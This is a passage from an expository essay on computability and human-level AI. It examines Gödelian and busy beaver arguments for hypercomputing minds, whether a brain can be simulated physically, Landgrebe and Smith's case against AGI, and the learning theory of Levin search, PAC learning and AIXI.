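5. So I am not F, whatever F is.

Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from supposing that a thinker knows it is sound. Given a few modest assumptions about belief, that supposition leads to a contradiction even if the thinker isn't a computer. Penrose answered in 1996 that his argument required people to trust only their beliefs about whether particular computations stop.

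In 2018 the philosopher Peter Koellner examined the question using exact rules for truth and for what an idealised mathematician can know. From these rules he proved Gödel's 1951 claim that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. The rules neither prove nor refute the first alternative on its own, which is the one Lucas and Penrose need.

### The busy beaver function

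Selmer Bringsjord, Owen Kellett and colleagues gave a more concrete argument in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006). They argue that people hypercompute, which means calculating a function that no Turing machine can. They intended the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive".

Their function comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Take every Turing machine with *n* states that uses only the symbols 0 and 1, and start each one on a tape full of zeros. Some run forever. Among those that stop, the largest number of steps is S(*n*), and the largest number of 1s left on the tape is Σ(*n*). Both are busy beaver functions. With two states, A and B, one machine achieves both records:

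| Step | State | Reads | Action | 1s on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Write 1, move right, go to B | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | Write 1, move left, go to A | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | Keep 1, move left, go to B | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | Write 1, move left, go to A | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | Write 1, move right, go to B | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | Stop | 4 |

So S(2) is 6 and Σ(2) is 4. If a program could calculate S(*n*) for every *n*, it could also solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. It would run an *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and if the machine was still going, the machine would never stop. No program can solve that problem, so no program can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*. But for any single *n*, some program prints S(*n*), because it is just a number.

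*Hypercomputing Minds* (Hertel, 2020) sets out the core of the 2006 argument. Its key assumption is that if the human mind can compute Σ(*n*), it can eventually compute Σ(*n* + 1). Starting from Σ(1), such a mind could compute every value, which no single machine can do. The argument is against the view that each person is equivalent to a machine below some fixed limit of complexity. Without that limit, a defender of the view could propose a larger machine for each new value.

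The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, and supporters of that assumption cite human progress on the first few values of the busy beaver function, Σ, as evidence. In *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a thesis that Bringsjord supervised, Kellett (2005) used a program to classify five-state machines. The program left 98 undecided. Kellett judged by visual inspection that none would stop, and claimed to have "cracked" Σ(5) by means beyond the reach of Turing machines.

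Kellett's program failed on those 98 machines, but that doesn't show that every program would. He compares people with the best partial solution to the halting problem that a Turing machine can offer, but there is no best one, since programmers can always extend a correct checker. Hertel offers his own progress on Σ(5) as further evidence, but he used automated proofs to settle 1,468,620 of 1,676,482 difficult machines.

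### The fifth value

In 2024 an online collaboration determined the Busy Beaver values for five-state machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that S(5) is 47,176,870 and Σ(5) is 4,098. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989. The hard part was proving that every machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would run forever. Kellett used a variant in which a machine can write or move in one step but not both, so the new proof doesn't test his value.

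There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration cut this number to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and rules that a machine never uses. Its members then wrote deciders, programs that each recognise some family of machines that stop or run forever. The deciders left thirteen machines undecided, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them behaves in an apparently chaotic way for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop.

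A contributor known as mxdys combined and extended this work in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The Coq proof lists the machines, runs the deciders and includes the thirteen special cases. A later version runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

The proof took human ingenuity, and it is consistent with the assumption that people can get from one value to the next. But it is not evidence of hypercomputation. The proof is a finite text that an ordinary computer can check, so a program with no insight could have found it, given enough time, by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one.

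The next value looks much harder. Blanchard and colleagues count about 1,214 undecided six-state machines, including one called Antihydra. Its behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which an even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and an odd one by (3*x* − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if the odd numbers up to some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic estimate makes this extremely unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens, so people have only a good guess here, as a program would.

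Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Allen Brady, who later solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues, alluding to these earlier predictions, now predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value. They could also be wrong, but the 2006 argument requires success at every number of states.

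At 25 states, the task includes a machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is false. At 748 states, it includes a machine that stops only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(748). People would need stronger axioms and would need to know that they could trust them. The busy beaver argument therefore has the same difficulty as Lucas's step 3.

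### From mathematical insight to induction

Rapaport (2022), arguing one side of a debate with Bringsjord in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no proof that cognition is uncomputable has been generally accepted. A future proof might be, but it would not automatically rule out human-level general intelligence in computers, which requires only rough parity with people. Lucas grants that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and he calls the question that defeats it "rather niggling". He also allows that engineers might one day build something with a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine.

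Such a proof would not establish premise 2 either. Someone who could answer every halting question could calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's rule to any accuracy. But Lucas and Penrose argue only that, for any given machine, people can settle some question that the machine can't. This ability is much weaker, and it concerns deductions about formal systems and computations. A mathematician could recognise the truth of every Gödel formula without being able to learn every computable pattern from data.

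Turing gave more modest examples of human induction. A burnt child avoids the fire, and most English children, who have heard only English, decide that everybody speaks it and that learning French is silly. He expected that a machine that drew conclusions by induction would sometimes make mistakes too.

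## 1985–2026: Whether a brain can be simulated, and what each answer implies

Arguments from logic have not shown that human reasoning is uncomputable. Physics addresses the question more directly, because a brain is a physical object. If a computer can reproduce the behavior of any physical object, it can reproduce what a brain does, and premise 2 is false.

### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned this idea into a principle of physics. It states that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that can exist. A machine works by finite means if it proceeds in steps, each step involves only a finite part of it, and its rules can be written down in full. "Perfectly" means that no experiment could distinguish the computer's outputs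 from the system's, even statistically.

A Turing machine can't meet this requirement for the systems of classical physics. A classical pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, and almost all of those angles take infinitely many digits to specify, but a Turing machine accepts only a finite input. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It could also do some tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but it can calculate only the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine can.

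Nobody needs a perfect simulation to get human-level abilities. The physical Church–Turing thesis only requires simulation to any desired accuracy, and a finite number of digits is enough for that. The thesis leads to an argument against premise 2:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer can simulate every such system to any desired accuracy.
3. So a computer can simulate a brain.
4. A sufficiently accurate simulation, connected to a keyboard or a robot body, could learn and carry out the intellectual tasks that the person can.
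5. So a computer could have human-level general intelligence.

A common objection to step 4 compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. A simulated calculator is a closer comparison because it gives real answers, and human-level general intelligence, as defined here, depends on what a system can learn and do. Whether the simulated brain would be conscious is a separate question.

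### Is the physical thesis true?

Some philosophers have written as if logicians established step 2 in the 1930s. John Searle claimed in 1992 that Church's thesis makes it trivially true that a computer can simulate the operations of a brain. Jack Copeland rejects this inference in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, because Church and Turing argued only about what a clerk can calculate by following rules. He regards the physical thesis as an open question that depends on the laws of nature.

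Deutsch also regarded his principle as empirical, and compared it to the third law of thermodynamics, which says that no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No measurement could directly refute that law, since no thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it. But physicists can check whether such a principle is consistent with their best-tested theories, and reject it if it isn't.

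A few results in physics look like counterexamples. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and later behave uncomputably. Nobody knows whether nature allows the starting conditions they used. Toby Cubitt and colleagues later proved that no program can determine, for every material in a somewhat artificial family of quantum materials, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy level and the next.

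A program can simulate a system even if some questions about the system are uncomputable. No program can determine for every input whether a universal Turing machine will stop, yet a laptop can simulate that machine step by step. Similarly, a program might be able to simulate a person day by day even if no program could predict whether she will ever change her mind about something.

One proof supports the physical thesis. In 1980 Turing's student Robin Gandy showed that no machine of a certain broad type can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Machines of this type work in separate steps, without randomness, and have a minimum size for their parts and a maximum speed at which effects travel through them. Gandy said that his proof doesn't cover machines whose quantities vary continuously. The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously, so someone could still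 argue that brains hypercompute.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of artificial neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and a weight may have infinitely many digits. If such a network's running time can grow exponentially with the length of its input, there is no limit to what it can compute. If the time can grow only polynomially, the network is limited but can still compute more than a Turing machine could in polynomial time.

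A simplified version of the trick shows where this power comes from. All programs are numbered, and the network has a weight between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it runs forever. If the weight begins 0.101, the network doubles it to get 1.01, and the digit before the point is the answer for the first program. The network then removes that digit and doubles again to get the next answer. After three doublings it has read 1, 0 and 1, so the third program stops. There are 2^*n* questions of *n* bits, so the network may need up to 2^*n* doublings to reach the right digit, which is why it needs exponential time.

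In *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, Siegelmann (2003) presented a model of this kind as a natural description of how the brain computes. If she is right, brains may be able to compute functions that no Turing machine can.

The American logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the networks produce uncomputable results only because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them. If all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, the networks can compute only what a Turing machine can. Siegelmann's own work is consistent with this objection. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from her laboratory at UMass Amherst, describes a hierarchy of networks between these two extremes, in which more powerful networks have weights of higher Kolmogorov complexity, measured in a way that accounts for limited resources.

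Even if nature supplied such a weight, a brain would have trouble reading it, because each doubling also doubles any error. If the weight is off by one part in a thousand, ten doublings make the error as large as the full range of possible weights, and any digits the network reads after that are meaningless. Making the weight a thousand times more precise would add only ten binary digits. A neuron's membrane voltage varies over roughly a tenth of a volt and fluctuates randomly by a noticeable fraction of a millivolt, so one might hope to read about ten digits.

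Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved a general result of this kind in the 1990s. Arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such machines, including noisy neural networks and networks of spiking neurons, to the power of finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Intuitively, if two states differ by less than the noise, the machine can't reliably do different things in them, so only finitely many states are of any use. (Finite automata can still be very capable. A laptop without external storage is one, since its memory can be in only finitely many states.)

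Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) found a version that doesn't need infinite precision. Its weights can be simple, but they change over time. Switching between two values is enough to exceed the power of a Turing machine, as long as nothing constrains the pattern of changes. Noise is less of a problem because the network receives the extra information one change at a time.

But an unconstrained series of switches between two values is an endless string of bits, and it could be the same list of answers to the halting problem. If a program generates the switches, an ordinary computer can simulate the whole network. So a defender of this proposal has to explain where a brain would get an uncomputable series. It could get one by chance, since an endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable. But Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved in 1956 that fair coin tosses don't let a machine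 compute any definite function that it couldn't compute without them. The outside world might provide a more useful series, but then a computer with a camera and a microphone could use it too.

Younger (2017) describes an optical network called OpticARNN and tests meant to verify that it exceeds the power of a Turing machine. Davis would object that, for any finite set of results, some Turing machine could produce the same ones. Deutsch had already given a good answer in 1985. People trust a calculator because they believe the physical theory behind its design, not because they have checked all its answers, which would only mean comparing it with other machines. A well-tested theory could in principle justify the belief that some device hypercomputes. For an optical network or a brain, though, the theory would have to account for noise.

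### Penrose and Hameroff's quantum proposal

Penrose thinks the uncomputable process in the brain is quantum. In the 1990s he and the American anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it takes place in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In quantum theory a molecule can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once. Penrose holds that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of the two states, and that it collapses sooner the more the states differ in where their mass is. He and Hameroff proposed that proteins in many microtubules stay in superposition together until they collapse, and that these collapses are moments of conscious experience.

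Quantum physics alone would not make the brain uncomputable. Standard quantum theory gives probabilities for the outcome of a collapse, and a computer can calculate them. Penrose's argument requires the outcome to follow some rule that no computer can follow, but nobody has written down such a rule, so there is nothing definite to test.

Most critics have instead asked whether superpositions could last long enough in a brain. Water molecules and ions constantly collide with the proteins and destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^−13 seconds. Events in neurons that matter for thinking take at least a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modeled a different arrangement from the one in the proposal. Their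 own figure was between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. They reached tens of milliseconds only by adding assumptions about how well the cell shields its microtubules.

Later experiments have tested parts of the proposal. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for faint radiation in a laboratory under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. They found too little for the simplest model of gravitational collapse to be true, although Penrose has held that collapse needn't produce any radiation. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they also carry materials inside neurons, so the effect could easily have an ordinary explanation. Neither experiment tested whether anything in the brain is uncomputable,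 which is the only part of the proposal that could support premise 2.

### A table for a whole life

Another argument works even if the brain does hypercompute. Because of noise, the senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in any second, and the muscles can produce only finitely many distinguishable movements. So there are only finitely many histories of input that a person could have within, say, 120 years. In principle, a table could list all of them and give, for each, something the person might do next. A program that looked up its next action in this table would behave like that person in every possible situation for a whole lifetime.

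The argument resembles one that Copeland gives about Turing's clerk. If the clerk has only finitely many states of mind, a finite set of tables can record what the clerk does in each, whatever powers those states may have. Copeland also reports a doubt raised by Gödel, who thought that the mind is always developing, so the number of its distinct states might grow towards infinity. That could matter for an immortal mathematician, but a person who lives for 120 years doesn't have time to go through infinitely many distinguishable states.

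So a program with a person's abilities exists in the mathematical sense. Taken literally, the claim that no program could match a person over a lifetime is false, however the brain works.

This doesn't show that anyone could find such a program. If the senses deliver a billion bits per second, the first 266 bits arrive in less than a millionth of a second and already allow more possible histories than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could store the table. Nor could anyone fill it in, because each person lives through only one history and researchers can't rewind a life to see how the person would have reacted to another.

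The argument also proves too little about the brain, because even if a brain contained a device that solved the halting problem, a lookup table could still match everything the person did with it during a lifetime. It is more useful to ask whether there is a program short enough to run that people have some way of finding.

### Landgrebe and Smith on models that nobody can obtain

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that there is no way to find one. They made the case in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and defended it in their paper of October 2026. They are strict materialists, so they aren't claiming that the mind involves anything beyond physics. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows:

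1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
2. That requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. They emphasise that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that the average over one long run can differ from the average over all possible runs. Watching one run, even for a long time, may therefore not show what to expect in general.

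Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But a typical player gets both factors about equally often, and a gain followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9. If many people start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about £13,000 because a few become enormously rich, while the typical player is left with about 50 pence.

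Landgrebe and Smith think this undermines machine learning. A program trained on examples should do well on new cases if they come from the same probability distribution as the examples. But human behaviour and its surroundings, they argue, keep producing cases from outside the distribution that any training set represents. If they are right, a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee a low error rate later.

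Their paper makes three objections to the argument from Deutsch's principle:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and physics has good models mostly for artificial or highly idealised situations.
- It says that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and the brain's initial state. A brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its environment, and nobody could measure all that.
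- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic process. It would not be a model that could predict what happens in an open environment.

Copeland and Deutsch would both accept that the principle is a conjecture, though a defender of premise 2 would need it to be false in a way that matters for brains. The objection about measurement seems right as a criticism of anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle. But it grants that the simulation is possible in principle, so it offers no help to someone who thinks that the brain does something uncomputable. (Landgrebe and Smith do write that processes nobody can model mathematically are "not computable", but by this they seem to mean that nobody could ever write the program.)

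The objection about single runs doesn't refute the claim that a computer could have human-level intelligence. A living person is also a single run of a non-ergodic process, and people don't have predictive models of everything around them. If an exact simulation of a carpenter controlled a suitable body, it would have the carpenter's skills and could encounter the real environment through its senses, as the carpenter does.

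### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport's main complaint is that the book confuses two meanings of "cannot". He calls it an epistemic cannot if no known mathematical method can model complex systems well enough, and a logical cannot, which is a much stronger claim, if no such method can exist. The book asserts the stronger claim and compares it to the proof about the halting problem, but Rapaport finds no such proof in it. Instead he finds phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such a method would need. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

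He also denies that engineers need to emulate a brain. In his terms, one system *simulates* another's ability if it computes the same function in any way, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same internal steps. For example, two programs can both sort a list of names correctly using different methods. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about emulation, but simulation would be enough for most AI researchers. Even a simulation doesn't have to match any particular person exactly, because human ability varies and the program only has to fall within that range.

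The book sometimes sets a higher standard. It requires self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, and it says inexact predictions are not enough for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks. Rapaport points out that human drivers have accidents and that people under pressure misunderstand one another. People act on incomplete models of the world, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't do so too. He adds that leaving things out is useful, because a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas in the balloon would fly worse than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure.

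This reply shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved a mathematical impossibility, but not that an adequate partial model exists. They accept that partial models can work for limited purposes, such as large language models producing mostly correct syntax, but they are confident that no model will remain reliable as circumstances keep changing. They also doubt that high benchmark scores are evidence against this. Their claim about reliability is a prediction about engineering, and it could be right even though no theorem supports it.

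### Does non-ergodicity prevent learning?

Non-ergodicity can't be the whole reason for Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. Suppose a bag contains one coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The average over all possible runs is 50% heads, but in every run the proportion settles at 70% or 30%, so the process is non-ergodic by their definition. Yet a very short program could identify the coin with near certainty after fifty tosses.

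Peters's gamble is just as easy to learn. A learner that looks at the factors by which wealth changes, rather than at wealth itself, soon finds that there are two and that they are about equally common. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems hard to learn.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem generalizes this point. It requires the source of the data to be computable, but doesn't require it to be ergodic. It covers the coins, the gamble, and every other process whose probabilities a program can calculate, including those whose behaviour keeps changing in response to their own past.

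Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably reply that the theorem is about a learner nobody can build. Its guarantee also gets weaker as the source gets more complicated. If the shortest program for a person's surroundings had 10^26 bits, the limit on the total squared error would be about 3.5 × 10^25, far more than the number of predictions anyone makes in a lifetime. So the theorem shows that non-ergodicity as such is not the obstacle, but it doesn't show that real programs can learn to cope with real environments.

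People are the best evidence that something can cope with non-ergodic processes. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to them without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. A brain can do this after one childhood's worth of experience. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them, and engineers train networks without first writing down equations for the task. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made a similar point in 1977 when he said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." None of this proves that training can reproduce what evolution and childhood produce, but it makes it hard to believe that a predictive model of the whole brain is the only way to build human-level intelligence.

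### What each answer implies for premise 2

If the brain is computable, people can't carry out ideal induction, so premise 2 is false. The weakened premise 2 is also false if it says that people need something uncomputable. The necessary computation could still be too large to run in practice, and if Landgrebe and Smith are right, finding the program might be a bigger obstacle than running it. Either obstacle would be a reason to accept the conclusion about computers, but not to accept premise 2.

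The brain might instead be uncomputable, but in a way that lets a computer approximate it as closely as anyone likes. For example, the strength of some connection between neurons might be a number with uncomputable digits. A program could store the first thirty digits and ignore the rest, which would make a difference far smaller than the brain's noise. Nobody's ability to learn French or repair a roof could depend on such small differences, so a computer could still have about the same abilities as a person.

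A brain like that couldn't carry out ideal induction even roughly. If a program could always calculate the probabilities of Solomonoff's rule to within 0.1, an adversary could use it to choose each bit so that the rule gave that bit a probability of at most 0.6. The rule would then give the first *t* bits a probability of at most 0.6^*t*. But the rule gives any sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). If the adversary's program were that long, these two limits would contradict each other by bit 1,357. So if a computer can predict a person's bets to any known accuracy, those bets must sometimes be far from the ideal ones.

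Premise 2 can be true only if the brain hypercomputes in a way that no computer can closely approximate. Even then, a defender of the premise would have to show that the brain uses this power to learn and that the result is ideal induction.

Uncomputable physics in the brain would not put human-level intelligence out of reach for machines in general. Deutsch points out that if a physical system's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. If microtubules were such a system, engineers could try to build devices that exploit the same physics, or grow microtubules and connect them to a computer. Penrose has allowed that a device built on such physics might be intelligent. It would not be a computer in Turing's sense, so engineers could build it even if no Turing machine could reach human-level intelligence.

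## 2000–2011: Learners with limited time and memory

The debate about brains leaves open how a computer would learn as well as people do. A common reply to premise 2 is that a resource-bounded learner, a program that learns within fixed limits of time, memory and data, is enough. This is plausible because people have such limits too, but the reply has little content until someone specifies a learner and shows what it can do. In the 2000s Hutter and several colleagues tried to derive one from Solomonoff's theory, using a search method from 1973. A separate theory from 1984 explains why a learner may need surprisingly few examples if its answers only have to be approximately correct.

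### Levin's search

Levin's method finds a program that solves a given problem, provided a computer can check proposed solutions. One such problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some work, but a computer can check a proposed pair with one multiplication.

A computer can't try all programs one after another, because the first one that runs forever would block the rest. Levin's method runs them in turns, and each additional bit of length halves a program's share of the time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. In phase *i*, the computer runs every program of up to *i* bits, and a program of *n* bits gets 2^(*i*−*n*) steps. In phase 30, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024 and a 30-bit program gets one. In phase 31,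 each of them gets twice as many.

If some program of *n* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, the search finds the solution within about 4 · 2^*n* · *t* steps, plus the time for checking. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about four billion steps, or a few seconds on a laptop. The halting problem does not block the search, because a program that never stops uses only its own share of the time.

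The trouble is the factor 2^*n*. For a 1,000-bit program it is about 10^301, and 1,000 bits is still a very short program.

Hutter later found a method that avoids multiplying by this factor and works for all well-defined problems. His colleague Schmidhuber describes it in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. The method spends part of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and it concentrates on running the program with the best proven time. Apart from a fixed amount of extra time for each type of problem, it is almost as fast as the fastest program that has such a proof. Schmidhuber notes that the extra time may be huge. His own proposal, the Gödel machine, could in principle reduce it by rewriting its own code whenever it has proved that the change is useful. When he described the machine in 2006, nobody had built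 a practical one.

### Valiant's approximately correct learner

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard of learning much easier to meet than Putnam's. The learner has a fixed class of hypotheses and sees examples drawn at random from some source. It succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a hypothesis that is right about nearly all further examples from the same source. Theorists call this *probably approximately correct* learning.

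Putnam's adversary can't defeat such a learner, because the adversary can't choose the next example after working out what the learner will predict, and the learner doesn't have to find patterns outside its class.

Suppose that each hypothesis in the class is exactly 1,000 bits long, so there are 2^1,000 of them, and that one of them is always right. How many examples does a learner need to be 99% confident of an error rate of at most 5%? The standard calculation goes like this:

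1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about more than 5% of the examples that the source produces.
2. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with a probability below 0.95. It agrees with *m* independent examples with a probability below 0.95^*m*, which is less than e^(−0.05*m*).
3. There are at most 2^1,000 bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all *m* examples is less than 2^1,000 · e^(−0.05*m*).
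4. This is at most 1% if *m* is at least (1,000 · ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.05, which comes to 13,956 examples after rounding up.

After 13,956 examples, the learner can pick any hypothesis that fits them all. Making the hypotheses one bit longer doubles their number but requires only about 14 more examples.

The calculation doesn't provide a way to find a hypothesis that fits. A blind search might have to try up to 2^1,000 of them, so the search can be infeasible even when the learner needs little data.

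But some classes don't need a blind search. For example, a bank might approve a loan exactly when the applicant meets every condition on a secret list, chosen from 1,000 possible conditions. There are 2^1,000 possible lists, so the bound is the same as before. A learner can start with all 1,000 conditions and cross out any that an approved applicant failed to meet. The remaining list always fits the examples, and 13,956 applicants require at most about 14 million checks, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

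Valiant counted a class as learnable only if an efficient method like this one could learn it. Researchers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method exists for some other classes. The latest arguments against human-level AI rely on such results.

The bound also assumes that the class contains a perfect hypothesis. Without that assumption, a similar calculation gives about 560,000 examples, still a modest number, to come within five percentage points of the best hypothesis in the class. A more serious assumption is that future examples come from the same source as past ones. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this holds for most of human life, but nobody has shown that people keep their error rates low when the source changes in ways their experience gave no hint of.

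### AIXI

Valiant's learner and Solomonoff's rule only predict, but people also have to act, and their actions affect what they see next. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended Solomonoff's rule to agents, producing AIXI.

The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. The agent should collect as much reward as possible over the next few cycles, up to some horizon. If it looks *m* cycles beyond the current one, AIXI's action in cycle *t* is

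*a*ₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ) · Σ 2^(−|*q*|)

It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

- The last sum covers every program *q* that could be the environment. When given the agent's past actions and some imagined future ones, *q* must print exactly the observations and rewards that the agent has already received, followed by an imagined future. As in Solomonoff's rule, a program of |*q*| bits has weight 2^(−|*q*|).
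- The bracket is the total reward in that imagined future.
- The earlier sums run over everything the environment might return in each future cycle. The maxima between them mean that the agent will choose the best available action each time.
- "arg max" picks the action in the current cycle that leads to the highest result.

For example, suppose that only two programs fit an agent's history so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. In both programs, pressing a red button gives 1 point. Pressing a blue button gives nothing in the shorter program and 3 points in the longer one. If the agent has one press left, red is better, because blue gives only 0.6 points on average.

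With ten presses left, the agent should try blue first. Pressing red every time would earn 10 points. If the agent presses blue, there is an 80% chance that it gets nothing and returns to red for 9 points, and a 20% chance that it discovers the better button and earns 30. Trying blue first therefore earns 13.2 points on average. The value of information follows from AIXI's formula, so AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration.

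AIXI inherits its uncomputability from Solomonoff's rule, and its definition also ignores the time and memory that computing takes. Hutter illustrates this with encrypted messages. A common type of encryption is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the two prime factors of a very large number. But the instruction "find the factors and use them to decode the message" is short, so AIXI would learn to read such messages from very few examples, even though no realistic computer could break the encryption.

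People can't break such codes in their heads either. The codes follow a computable pattern that ideal induction would learn, so people's failure to learn it counts against the claim that they carry out ideal induction.

### AIXItl and what it outperforms

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, unlike the programs in AIXI's formula, which are candidate environments. Each candidate outputs a proposed action and a claimed reward, and AIXItl chooses among the proposals.

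A candidate that always claimed a million points would win every time, so Hutter requires honest claims. A claim is valid if it never exceeds the reward that the candidate could expect to earn under the same weighted mixture of environments that AIXI uses. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of some fixed length *P* and keep those that are proofs that a certain candidate's claims are always valid.
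2. Discard the candidates that are longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining candidate on the history so far for at most *t* steps. Treat a candidate that hasn't finished in time as claiming 0.
4. Carry out the action proposed by the candidate with the highest claim.

Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with every program that has at most *l* bits, takes at most *t* steps per cycle and has a validity proof of length at most *P*. After any history, AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as high as that of any of these programs. By Hutter's definition, this makes AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than they are.

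This result is weaker than it may sound. A program that played superb chess but output no estimate of its reward would have a claim of 0, so AIXItl could pass it over. AIXItl could also pass over a program whose estimates were valid if the shortest proof of their validity was too long. Hutter acknowledges both gaps. He also points out that AIXItl can switch between candidates from one cycle to the next, so each has to be able to continue a plan that another began. Finally, claims concern expected reward over a mixture of environments, so the theorem doesn't imply that AIXItl will earn more than a rival in the actual environment.

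Each decision takes about *t* · 2^*l* steps. For *l* = 50 and *t* = one million, that is about 10^21 steps, or about 36,000 years at a billion steps per second. Few interesting agents would fit in 50 bits, which is about six characters of text.

The search for proofs takes even more steps, about *P*² · 2^*P*. *P* normally has to be much larger than *l*, since a proof about a program has to include the program. If a *P* of 200 bits were enough, the search would take about 6 × 10^64 steps.

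Hutter concludes that if some program outperforms human intelligence and satisfies the conditions of his theorem, AIXItl will outperform human intelligence too, apart from a very large constant factor in computing time. He says explicitly that the existence of such a program is an assumption, which all of AI shares, so AIXItl can't persuade someone who rejects it. But AIXItl does show that if a suitable program exists, discovering it doesn't require an uncomputable step, although this particular method takes an absurd amount of computing time.

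Hutter also suggests that evolution may have given people an advantage that no short learning program could reproduce. Our genes might store something like the first binary digits of Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops, and these digits might guide our reasoning. The first *n* digits contain enough information to determine whether each of about 2^*n* programs stops.

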